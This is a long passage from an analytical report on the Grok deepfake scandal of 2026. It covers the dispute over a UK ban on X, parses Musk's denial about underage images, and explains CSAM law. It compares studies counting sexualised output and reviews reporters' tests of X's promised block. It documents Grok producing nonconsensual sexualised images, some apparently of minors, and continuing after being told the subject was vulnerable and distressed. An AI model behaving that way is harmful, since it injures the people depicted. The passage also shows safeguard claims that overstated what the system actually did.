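Within days of the threat from one member of Congress, the State Department also opposed a British ban on X. Sarah Rogers, its under-secretary for public diplomacy, wrote on 11 January that Britain was contemplating "a Russia-style X ban, to protect them from bikini images", as The Independent's *US official warns UK against ‘Russia-style’ ban on X over AI-generated images* (2026) reports. Her phrase left out the pictures of children. On 13 January she told the broadcaster GB News that "nothing is off the table" if Starmer went ahead with a ban. Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk’s X* reports, citing the Telegraph, that the department was considering travel bans on British officials.

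The American government was in an awkward position to champion free speech, because in late 2025 it had banned Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate from entering the country, saying he had helped to censor American platforms.

Some of Musk's usual allies criticised the images. The Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote on 7 January that many of them clearly violated the Take It Down Act and that X should put guardrails in place, though he was encouraged by its removal of unlawful pictures. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that Vice-President JD Vance had agreed in a private meeting that the manipulation of images of women and children was "entirely unacceptable" (The Independent, *JD Vance backs UK over ‘unacceptable’ sexualised AI images on X*). Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, called the images "horrible in every way" and said X needed to go further,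 but he thought a ban would be an attack on free speech.

### Whether it was censorship

Musk's charge of censorship is strongest against a national block on X. Kendall told MPs that 19 million people in Britain used the platform and that it was the main news source for more than a quarter of them. A block would cut them all off from lawful posts because of what some users had asked Grok to make.

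Civil liberties groups objected for this reason. Ari Cohn of FIRE, an American free speech organisation, called a ban "a grave mistake" and said the authorities should prosecute the people who create and share unlawful content. New Zealand's Free Speech Union, in *UK threat to ban X reveals how safety rhetoric becomes censorship infrastructure* (2026), saw the threat as proof of how quickly rules against illegal content can end up silencing whole platforms. DiResta and Szóka, who criticise Musk harshly, also oppose banning platforms.

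A British court would probably have shared some of these concerns. In *Why Europe Could Block X Over Grok Scandal But Probably Won’t*, Bennett (2026) cites a 2012 European Court of Human Rights ruling against Turkey, which had blocked a whole group of Google-hosted sites because one carried illegal content. British courts must follow the same human rights convention. Bennett, who used to run Ofcom's international online safety work, thought a block on X was unlikely to be judged proportionate and would be easy to evade with a virtual private network. He wanted regulators to try fines and their other powers first.

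Ministers could not impose a block themselves. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom must ask a court, which can order a block only if it is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Ofcom said later in January that it would have to clear a "high bar" before asking, according to *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’* (Figueiredo, 2026). Narrower measures than blocking X were also available. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and xAI could have suspended image editing while it worked on better safeguards.

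Ofcom's ordinary powers are harder to describe as censorship. The regulator says it is "not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to take down. It judges a company's systems and must let the company respond before making a final decision. The act doesn't require X to restrict what people in other countries see.

This arrangement still puts some pressure on lawful speech. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, so a cautious platform has a reason to remove more than the law requires. DiResta and Szóka raise a similar worry about American proposals to penalise platforms for every illegal image they miss. Before Ofcom, an independent regulator, had finished assessing X's reply, Kendall was also publicly urging it to use its full powers. Musk could have argued either point seriously, but in these posts he attacked the government's motives.

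DiResta and Szóka think Musk and his allies conflate three claims when they allege censorship: that someone is suppressing speech, that the suppression is illegal, and that it violates the values behind free speech. Removing a sexualised picture of a woman who never agreed to it does suppress something in the barest sense, but that doesn't make the removal illegal or wrong, and X's own rules already required it for nonconsensual intimate images. *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* (2026), by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, goes further and sharply contrasts the Grok case with the real censorship of Iran's internet blackout. The contrast is convincing for removing the images, but less convincing for blocking all of X.

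X's treatment of St. Clair is also hard to reconcile with Musk's defence of free speech. She told Nolan that after she spoke out about the images, X removed her verified status without notice or a refund, though the timing does not prove retaliation.

### What the charge left unanswered

A week earlier, Musk had accepted that some content people made with Grok was illegal and promised consequences for those who made it. When he alleged censorship, he didn't say which of the government's demands went beyond action against illegal content. Ministers wanted X to keep illegal images off the platform, which it could do without restricting anyone's political opinions.

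He also did not explain why subscribers should still be able to use Grok to undress strangers in images, or why everyone could still use the edit button. He said nothing in those posts about the women's consent. By then, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse material from the internet, had confirmed that people had used Grok to create "criminal imagery" of children aged 11 to 13. Even people who opposed any block on X had reason to ask what xAI was doing about that imagery.

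On the evening of 12 January, Starmer said that protecting abusive users instead of the women and children they abused showed "a total distortion of priorities", Roch Valley Radio reported. Ofcom had opened a formal investigation of X that morning. Asked by the BBC for a response, X referred it to the warning to users that X Safety had posted at the start of the month, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

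## 14 January 2026: Musk says he knows of no naked underage images

On Wednesday 14 January, two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, Musk wrote on X that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" generated by Grok, adding, "Literally zero". He said that Grok obviously did not generate images spontaneously, but only when users requested them, and that it would refuse requests for illegal images because its operating principle was to obey the laws of "any given country or state". He acknowledged that "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts might sometimes do something unexpected, and said that when this happened "we fix the bug immediately". *Elon Musk denies claims Grok generated illegal child sexual content* (Etyang, 2026) reports most of the post, and DiResta and Szóka quote the end of it.

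According to Condia's *I'm Not Aware*, the post came hours before California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI. X also announced new restrictions on Grok within hours.

News outlets reported Musk's denial differently. Reuters' *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* (2026) kept to his wording in its first sentence. The headline of Arise News' *Elon Musk* said he claimed Grok "Has Generated Zero Illegal Images", while Etyang gave a third version, in which Musk saw "literally zero" evidence for the allegations. TechRadar's *‘It will refuse to produce anything illegal’* was inconsistent, as its summary says Musk insisted that Grok never created certain kinds of images, but its opening sentence says only that he was aware of none. Condia recognised that Musk was talking about his own awareness, but stretched the denial to cover sexualised images of women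 as well as children.

### What the words cover

The word "aware" makes Musk's first sentence a claim about what he knew. It could be true even if such images existed, but not if someone had shown them to him. Musk didn't say whether he had asked anyone at xAI to look for them. If nobody had checked, his statement could be true, but the public would learn very little from it.

The word "naked" in Musk's statement excludes most of the images people were complaining about. Bloomberg had reported on 2 January that Grok published images of minors "in minimal clothing", in apparent breach of xAI's own policy. Musk's statement doesn't cover pictures of minors in underwear or swimwear. It is less clear whether it covers topless pictures or pictures in transparent clothing, which can leave a person exposed. Most people would probably count a topless picture of a 12-year-old girl as a naked underage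 image, but the post's wording is open to dispute.

"Literally zero" grammatically belongs to the sentence before it, so it means that Musk knew of zero such images. But because it stands alone and "literally" makes it sound as if someone had counted, readers could reasonably take it as a claim about Grok's output.

The phrase "generated by Grok" covers the app and the website as well as the @Grok account's public replies. The most serious evidence concerns pictures made outside X.

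In the rest of the post, Musk made claims about how Grok behaves that outsiders can test. The claim that Grok acts only on requests is true, though few people had suggested otherwise. It repeats the 3 January argument that the user is the one responsible. The claim that Grok refuses anything illegal is much stronger. To do that, Grok would have to identify which country's law applied, and a picture that @Grok posts under a stranger's photograph may involve a user in one country, a target in a second and readers in dozens more.

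### When an image of a minor is illegal without nudity

American federal law still uses the term "child pornography" for CSAM. The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines it as a visual depiction of a person under 18 engaging in "sexually explicit conduct", and expressly includes computer-generated pictures. Such conduct covers real or simulated sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area.

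The definition doesn't mention nakedness. In 1994 Congress declared, in what is now a note to the law in the U.S. Code, that an exhibition of this kind "is not limited to nude exhibitions" and need not show the outline of the body through clothing. A picture of a clothed child can therefore be CSAM if it presents the child's body lasciviously.

The statute also covers pictures, including altered photographs, that have been "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A minor is identifiable if the face, likeness or another distinguishing feature makes the child recognisable as an actual person, and prosecutors don't have to prove who the child is. Distributing such a picture, or producing one to distribute, carries up to 15 years in prison. In some other cases, defendants can avoid conviction by showing that no actual minor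 was used to make the image, but they can't use that defence when the picture shows an identifiable minor. Many of Grok's pictures began as photographs that real people had posted, so this part of the statute fits them best.

Nudity matters more when a realistic computer-generated picture shows no particular child, because the statute then defines sexually explicit conduct more narrowly. An exhibition must be either simulated or "graphic", meaning that a viewer can see part of the genitals or pubic area.

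A bikini alone is not enough under either definition. The statute doesn't define "lascivious", so a court has to judge how the picture presents the child. DiResta and Szóka, who want X to remove sexualised bikini pictures of a 14-year-old actress, think the pictures probably don't qualify as CSAM under American law.

The test in England and Wales is looser. According to UK government guidance for investigators, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make, show or distribute an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. Parliament added the term in 1994 to keep up with digital technology, and it covers realistic pictures from an image generator. Possessing an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child is a separate offence under a 1988 act.

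No statute defines "indecent". According to the London law firm JD Spicer Zeb, a jury decides whether the picture offends recognised standards of propriety. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the picture shows a sexual act or focuses on a particular part of the body, so a picture of a partly dressed child may be criminal in Britain and lawful in the United States. Cartoons and other images that don't look like photographs come under a third law, from 2009. The Crown Prosecution Service describes that law's test as stricter, since the image must be both pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or obscene.

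In both countries, then, whether the child is naked does not settle whether an image is illegal. A reader could easily take Musk's first sentence, about nakedness, as evidence for his third, about illegality.

### Evidence from X before the post

By 14 January, reporters and researchers had been sampling @Grok's output for almost two weeks. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), which reported the ten-minute count of 2 January, found that most of the targets were young women but could not immediately establish most of their ages. Separately, it found several cases of Grok creating sexualised images of children. The count shows how readily Grok complied at one moment, but Reuters said it couldn't determine the full scale of the surge.

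In *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that investigates platforms' algorithms, analyzed 20,000 images that @Grok had generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. It collected the images without filtering by content and used Google's Gemini model to estimate the apparent age and clothing of the people shown. About 53% of the images contained someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and about 2%, or roughly 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger.

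That 2% includes 18-year-olds, who are legally adults, and children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud reviewed this group by hand and identified 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, mostly bikinis or transparent clothing. Some of the children in the wider group looked younger than five.

The model estimated ages from appearance. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and confirmed the overall figures for minimal attire, but looking at an image cannot confirm a stranger's age. The median apparent age of the women in the sample was 22.5, so an error of a few years could misclassify many of them, either as minors or as adults. Bouchaud also said the analysis was not a legal assessment.

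One group of examples is more serious than the totals suggest. Teenagers had posted pictures of themselves, some with a harmless request to Grok, and other users replied with requests of their own. Under one such post, a user asked for an explicitly sexual picture. Bouchaud withheld the results to limit the harm, but reports that @Grok complied with this request and the others listed from the thread. If the person was under 18, the picture could meet even the American definition, because it was made from a photograph of a real, recognisable teenager.

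AI Forensics published its findings on 5 January, and Fortune (2026) reported them the next day. Bouchaud told The Independent that nonconsensual sexual imagery of women, "sometimes appearing very young", was "widespread rather than exceptional".

In the third count, Genevieve Oh found a rate of about 6,700 images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That makes about 160,000 over the 24 hours. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot. These figures don't separate minors from adults, so they don't directly bear on Musk's first sentence.

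### Evidence from Grok's app and website

The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, made the finding that comes closest to contradicting Musk's first sentence. Carroll (2026) reported on 7 January, in *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok*, that members of the public had for days been sending the charity pictures they attributed to Grok, and that none had crossed the legal threshold. Its analysts then found pictures that did cross it on the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach with special software.

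The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the pictures were "sexualised and topless" images of girls aged between 11 and 13, and that users of the forum boasted of making them with Grok Imagine. The charity's analysts considered them CSAM under British law. Capital Business' *Elon Musk’s Grok AI appears to have made child sexual imagery*, which republished a BBC report, adds that they fell into Category C, British law's lowest category of criminal images of children.

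The charity's analysts could judge from the images that they were criminal, but the charity was less certain that Grok had made them, saying only that the imagery "appears to have been created" with the tool. NBC News' *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) bases the link to Grok on what the forum's users said. Those users might be wrong or lying about the software they use, though they have no obvious reason to credit Grok for another program's work.

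Part of the charity's finding helps Musk. According to Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026), the charity classed the dark web pictures as clearly illegal, "unlike anything it found" from the chatbot on X. The charity had not searched all of @Grok's output, but the specialists who viewed the reported pictures did not consider them criminal.

AI Forensics also examined about 800 items from Grok's app and website. On 7 January, *Wired* and AI Forensics reported that people were using the website to make fully explicit pornography. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief AI Forensics published later that month, describes images and videos with full nudity or sexual acts, "vastly more explicit" than what @Grok posted. DiResta and Szóka mention reports that some users had asked for explicit scenes with figures who looked very young.

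By the time of the brief, the group had analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok. Most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and some showed people who the researchers suspected were minors. The researchers could only suspect this because the people were synthetic and had no real age. They sent that material to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that reports child abuse material. AI Forensics was still finding such images on 19 January. The sets can't show how common such images were, because the researchers saw only a small part of what people had made in private.

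### The estimate of three million images

The largest figures appeared on 22 January, eight days after the post. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that @Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One model picked out images of women and the other judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the images were probably sexualised images of women. Applying that share to the 4.4 million images that @Grok posted from 31 December to 8 January gives about 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

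The Center for Countering Digital Hate published a broader estimate on the same day, based on a random sample of 20,000 images that @Grok had posted publicly on X from 29 December to 8 January. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) puts the total posted in that period at more than 4.6 million. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the centre classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that it identified as sexualised images of children.

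Going from the sample to the total takes one multiplication. The centre's figures imply a total of about 4,621,000 images, so each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X:

- Sexualised images: 12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million
- Sexualised images that appear to show children: 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300

If the sample was random, sampling error alone could put the first figure off by about 30,000 either way at the usual 95% level, which is small relative to the total. The second figure is less precise because it rests on only 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

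Mistakes about age could affect the estimate more. According to Red Hot Cyber, the centre used one of OpenAI's models to assess realism, sexual content and age, so the ages are also judged from appearance. If half of the 101 pictures showed young-looking adults, the estimate would drop to under 12,000. Mistaking children for adults would have made the estimate too low.

Bouchaud's sample, which was the same size, provides a rough check. It contained 30 images of young-looking women and girls in minimal attire, against the centre's 101. At Bouchaud's rate, 4.6 million images would include about 6,900 of this kind. The lower number does not correct the higher one, because the samples cover different days and use different definitions, and Bouchaud did not claim to have a representative one. But both suggest that there were thousands of such pictures on X.

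The centre's definition of "sexualised" was also broad. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes it as covering realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. A picture of a girl in an ordinary swimsuit would count, although it might be lawful in both Britain and the United States. The centre did not look at users' requests, so its estimate of three million also includes pictures that users requested of themselves and pictures of people who never existed.

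For these reasons, the estimate of 23,000 is not a count of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reported that Grok had created CSAM every 41 seconds. That interval is correct for sexualised images that appear to show children, but nobody has established how many of those were illegal. The estimate also leaves out about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, which the centre counted separately, and anything people made in the app or on the website that @Grok did not post.

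| Count | Published | What it covered | Sexualised | Appearing to be minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 2 January | 102 requests in ten minutes | At least 28 met fully or partly | Several cases, found separately |
| Bouchaud | 5 January | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | 53% in minimal attire | 2% aged 18 or under in any clothing; 30 images in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | 7 January | @Grok's images over 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | 6,700 an hour | No figure |
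| Conger and colleagues | 22 January | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | At least 41% (women only) | No figure |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 22 January | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | 65% | 101 images (0.5%) |

The percentages differ because the counts cover different days and use different definitions of the category. In all of them, sexualised pictures made up a large share of what @Grok posted, and at the peak probably most of it.

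### Which findings contradict the post

No outside count can prove what Musk knew, and evidence of what people inside xAI knew came later, through American lawsuits. But he had many chances to learn of the allegation. The Internet Watch Foundation had published its finding a week earlier, and the BBC had asked X and xAI to comment on it. On the night of 9 January, Musk was attacking the British government's response to the same scandal. By 14 January he had very likely heard that a British charity was linking Grok to topless pictures of girls. He may still have doubted that Grok made them, or never have seen one, and in either case his first sentence would be true as worded.

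If Musk meant "literally zero" as a claim about the facts, it is probably false. The charity's pictures contradict it unless the forum's users were wrong about the tool or "naked" excludes "topless". Bouchaud's example of an explicit picture of a teenager may contradict it too, depending on what the picture showed and how old the person was.

The claim that Grok refuses anything illegal is harder to defend, even if everyone shown was an adult. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime in Britain, as Kendall had told MPs, and @Grok was making such pictures and posting them in the same step. There was also good reason to suspect that the people shown had not agreed. In Bouchaud's separate sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok, 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. It is uncertain whether a court would treat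 xAI as the one sharing the pictures, but a chatbot that obeyed the laws of "any given country" would have turned down many of these requests.

Musk's explanation for failures does not fit the evidence well either. AI Forensics found that users "did not need to circumvent the system" and got the images with simple requests. Hostile users may have tricked Grok in some cases, but that can't explain half of a large unfiltered sample.

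xAI also did not fix the problem immediately after 28 December, when the companies say they became aware of it. AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. This improvement was under way when Musk posted, but it took about two weeks. Part of the drop may also have come from the paywall, which changed who could make requests. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample, or about 29 pictures, were still accessible on X on 15 January.

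The counts of sexualised women do not contradict Musk's first sentence, and the 23,000 images of children contradict it only where the child was naked, which the centre's category did not require. But the figures undermine the post's impression that Grok did not sexualise minors and broke the rules only when someone hacked it. Of the figures already public, the 30 pictures in Bouchaud's sample undermined that impression most. Anyone who had read about them would have noticed how much Musk's denial depended on the word "naked".

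### The follow-up on adult nudity

Musk also said that Grok, with its NSFW ("not safe for work") setting on, was meant to allow the bare upper bodies of imaginary adults but not of real people, according to RobotDyn's *Elon Musk and Grok’s Daring Adventure in AI Censorship*. He compared this standard to R-rated films on Apple TV. In American cinemas, people under 17 need an adult with them to see an R-rated film. Advocacy groups were pressing Apple to drop Grok from its app store at the time, so he may have chosen the Apple example deliberately.

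This statement described a rule, but outsiders had already found output that went well beyond it. A week earlier, *Wired* and AI Forensics had reported on material that included full nudity and sexual acts. Grok's "spicy" setting had also produced explicit video of Taylor Swift, a real person, in August 2025.

The rule also depends on Grok telling adults from minors. An imaginary person has no date of birth, so Grok can estimate age only from the request and how old the figure looks. If xAI permits topless pictures of invented adults, it has to decide how old a figure must look. Musk didn't say where xAI had set that limit.

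## 14 January to June 2026: X promises a block and outsiders test it

Late on 14 January, a few hours after Musk's denial, X Safety announced that Grok would stop editing images on X to put real people in revealing clothing. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026), from the Associated Press, reported that the rule applied to everyone, including paying subscribers. It covered edits made through "the Grok account" (@Grok).

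X also said that only subscribers could create or edit images through @Grok, a limit it had introduced the week before. It said the limit would help it hold people accountable if they used @Grok to break the law or X's policies. If the new block worked, the limit no longer mattered for undressing requests, because subscribers couldn't make those edits either.

The announcement also included a geoblock. Diciu reports in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that X said it would stop all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". This applied to @Grok and to the Grok chat inside X.

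The block and the geoblock overlapped confusingly. The block covered edits to photographs, while the geoblock covered generating images, which can include drawing someone from a text request alone. On a literal reading, a user in a country without such a law could no longer have @Grok edit a colleague's photograph, but could still ask it for a new picture of an actress in a bikini. In the Grok chat inside X, the user might still have been able to do both.

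Kurtenbach merged the two measures and reported that Grok would refuse the edits only where they were illegal. By 26 January, CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* was quoting a version of the sentence about edits that included the words "on X globally". The first reports don't include those words, so X may have amended its post.

X did not name the jurisdictions where it considered the images illegal. British law, for example, was still clearer about sharing such images than about making them, so X could have argued either way about whether Britain was one. A geoblock also depends on where the user appears to be, so it does not protect a woman in a country with a strict law from someone who makes the picture elsewhere.

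Diciu noted that X hadn't said whether people could still make such images in Grok's standalone app and then post them on X. The companies later told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that on 8 January xAI had stopped @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and that on 14 January it had extended the same measures to the Grok chat inside X, the standalone app and the website.

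If that is right, part of what X announced on 14 January had already been in place for six days. The earlier date fits AI Forensics' finding that pictures of people in minimal attire had become much rarer on @Grok by 13 and 14 January. The claim about the other routes is hard to reconcile with what reporters found over the next two weeks.

### Whether Grok already refused illegal requests

Musk had written that afternoon that Grok refused illegal requests. If Grok had been refusing them, X would have had little need for a geoblock. The business news site Quartz observed that X was conceding that Grok could make these images and that the limits on it might vary with the user's location.

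Musk may have been describing a goal. He controls both companies, so he may also have known that new restrictions were coming and described them as already in place. In his post, he acknowledged that failures could happen but blamed them on "adversarial hacking". A geoblock also stops people who simply ask for the picture, so it isn't a fix for hacking.

X's geoblock also works differently from the refusals Musk described, in which Grok follows local law and declines any request that would break it. The company has to decide which countries forbid the images, and its filters have to recognise forbidden requests. A mistake at either step lets the image through, even if Grok is supposed to obey local law.

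### What reporters could still make

The morning after the announcement, the Associated Press confirmed that people without a subscription could still use the "Edit Image" button on X, as well as the Grok app and website. A free account based in California also produced images of people in bikinis. But the AP didn't say whether the pictures showed real people, so the test is weak evidence about whether Grok could still undress them.

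To test undressing directly, reporters at The Guardian gave the standalone version of Grok Imagine photographs of real, fully clothed women and asked it to put them in bikinis. According to Diciu, the tool went further and made short videos of the women undressing, which the reporters could post on X with no sign of moderation. X had worded its block around the @Grok account, so it could say that the standalone version fell outside the promise, but the videos still ended up on X, where its rules applied.

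Reuters published the most carefully documented test, *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, on 3 February. Six men and three women in the United States and Britain gave the Grok chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They told it the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to the editing.

Between 14 and 16 January, reporters asked Grok for sexualised images of people 55 times, and it produced them 45 times. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that the man in a photograph had survived childhood abuse, and later that he was crying over the pictures, but it kept making more.

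The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January, and Grok complied in 29 of 43 attempts, or 67%. Reuters couldn't determine whether xAI had changed something or the drop was random. The batches were so small that, if nothing had changed and the requests were comparable, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In the other 17, it gave no answer or a generic error, or drew someone who looked computer-generated. Some of the errors may have come from filters blocking the request. Even so, explicit refusals were rare, although Musk had said Grok would refuse illegal requests on principle.

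The reporters' results show that moving a request from the public @Grok account to the chatbot was often enough to get the image. They don't show that the block on @Grok had failed, since Reuters found that the account was no longer producing sexualised pictures in the same numbers. They also don't show that Grok was making images that American law forbids, because the reporters didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts.

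OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined when the reporters sent them identical or nearly identical requests. The comparison Musk made on 9 January between Grok and other AI programs is much less favourable to Grok when the picture shows a real person who, as far as the program knows, has said no.

CBS News is the only one of these outlets known to have tested Grok from more than one apparent location. On Monday 26 January, it used a device in Britain and a virtual private network that made the user appear to be in Belgium or the United States. A reporter had agreed to be the subject, and both the free app and the Grok tool for verified users on X produced pictures of the reporter in a transparent bikini.

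CBS News doesn't say how many attempts it made, so its test can't show how often Grok complied. But even a few successes show that X had not closed the route. Either the geoblock covered Britain or Belgium and failed to stop these pictures, or X had left out both countries, even though British ministers were threatening to support a ban on the whole platform.

Grok told CBS News that it didn't know who was in the photograph and so would "treat this as fictional/fun image editing". That explanation proves little about how Grok's filters work, but a rule against undressing real people requires the system to decide whether the person in an image is real. Private people are much harder to identify by face than celebrities, so a filter that protected only recognisable people would not protect private people who had posted photographs of themselves.

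Another test suggested that the filters might treat men and women differently. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that a male reporter at The Verge tried Grok on pictures of himself. The app, the chatbot on X and the website all undressed him for free, and the website didn't require an account. Grok blurred some results, but others were more explicit than he had requested.

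Engadget thought Grok might have stopped doing this to women. Reuters' results make that doubtful, because Grok had also put a woman in a bikini after a reporter said the woman hadn't given permission. Reuters didn't publish separate success rates for men and women, so a smaller difference remains possible.

When Euronews Next asked Grok for a sexual image on 20 January, Grok declined, citing new blocks on pictures of real people (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). This was a single request, and AI Forensics had analysed its set of mostly explicit conversations with Grok the day before.

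| Tester | Date | Apparent location | Route | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | 15 January | California for the bikini images | Edit button, app and website | Not given | Tools open to free users; images of people in bikinis |
| The Guardian | Mid-January | Not given | Standalone Grok Imagine | Not given | Videos of real women undressing |
| Reuters, first batch | 14 to 16 January | US and Britain | Grok chatbot | 55 | 45 sexualised images |
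| Euronews Next | 20 January | Not given | Grok | 1 reported | Refused |
| CBS News | 26 January | Britain, Belgium and US | App, and Grok for verified users on X | Not given | Complied on both |
| Reuters, second batch | 27 to 28 January | US and Britain | Grok chatbot | 43 | 29 sexualised images |
| The Verge | By early February | Not given | App, chatbot on X and website | Not given | Mostly complied, some results blurred |

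xAI sent CBS News, Reuters and Euronews Next its usual automated reply. Neither company told Reuters whether it had changed anything between the two batches.

### Three governments lift their blocks

During these weeks, three Southeast Asian governments were deciding whether to restore access to Grok. Indonesia had blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. The Philippines blocked it on 16 January, two days after X's announcement, so the promise evidently had not satisfied the authorities there.

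The Philippine block was the shortest. The country's technology department cited laws on child pornography and cybercrime. It lifted the block on 21 January after xAI promised to remove particular tools to address child safety concerns.

Malaysia's communications regulator had restricted Grok over repeated misuse, including manipulated images of women and minors, according to The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026). The regulator had also appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings. Officials met X's representatives on 21 January, and the regulator restored access two days later.

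The MCMC, Malaysia's communications regulator, said it lifted its temporary restriction on Grok because X had "confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented", as quoted in Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The Sun Malaysia noted that the regulator did not specify the measures, though it said the authorities were monitoring X's compliance. Malaysians therefore couldn't check whether X had done what it promised.

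Indonesia kept its block on Grok until 1 February, lifting it after X Corp. made written commitments. The company's letter to the communications minister listed stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal policies and enforcement, and procedures for responding to incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) reports that the ministry was restoring access "on a conditional basis and under strict supervision". Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of monitoring online services, said the ministry could re-evaluate the arrangement at any time, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*.

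Of the three governments, Indonesia could most easily hold the company to its promises, because it had a letter to compare with Grok's behaviour and had said publicly that its approval was conditional. But the letter came from X Corp., not xAI, which runs the standalone app and website.

The reporters' results don't prove that X or xAI broke these promises, because none of the tests with a known location took place in Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines. A geoblock could have worked there while Grok complied with requests from London. The tests do show that an assurance from the companies needed checking. Reuters asked the Malaysian regulator and the Philippine cybercrime centre for comment, but neither responded.

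European authorities had not blocked Grok. Ofcom called X's announcement "a welcome development" but continued its investigation, and the European Commission said only that it would carefully assess the changes.

### The March limit and *Wired*'s findings in June

By 19 March, xAI had restricted Grok Imagine on its app and website to subscribers. The companies told the Canadian regulator that people without a subscription could still make a limited amount of material in Grok's chat tab. The change mostly ended the free and sometimes anonymous use that The Verge had found. Like the January paywall, it placed no new limits on subscribers. CBS News had obtained some of its pictures through the tool for verified users.

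xAI also told the regulator that it had improved its filters for requests to remove or alter clothing and its detection of images of minors. It had started searching social media for pictures that broke its rules, and was testing a system that would take more of a request's context into account. These measures address the model's output more directly than a paywall does.

The companies gave little evidence of how well any of this worked. In March, X Corp. said its first round of changes had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada said it was unclear what total had been halved. AI Forensics had already measured a larger improvement on @Grok by mid-January, so it and X Corp. were probably counting different things.

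X Corp. said that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or nonconsensual intimate images after reports from Canadian users. xAI had no reliable way to produce a comparable figure for the app and website, so it couldn't show that it had solved the problem there. In June, the regulator concluded that neither company had demonstrated that its safeguards were effective.

In April, after a report by NBC News, X Safety said it prohibited users from making explicit deepfakes without consent and "from using our tools to undress real people". This describes a rule, whereas in January X had claimed to have technology that stopped the edits, a stronger claim that outsiders can test.

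*Wired* published its own findings in June, which IBTimes UK summarises in *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The magazine reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of celebrities and a politician who had not consented. The material included full nudity and sexual acts. Some of it was photorealistic, and some had appeared on X only days earlier.

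*Wired* searched only the links it could find, and Grok keeps users' creations private by default, so the total is hard to estimate from the number found. The website also hides the dates of its images. Some may have been made before xAI added its newer filters, in which case xAI's failure was not finding and removing them.

The findings also conflict with Musk's rule of 14 January, which allowed only topless images, and only of imaginary adults. The women in these pictures were real and famous, which should make them the easiest people for a filter to recognise. *Wired* also found fully explicit videos of apparently synthetic women, which went beyond what Musk had said was allowed for imaginary adults. xAI's terms of service at the time were looser than his description and said that Grok might generate "sexual situations".

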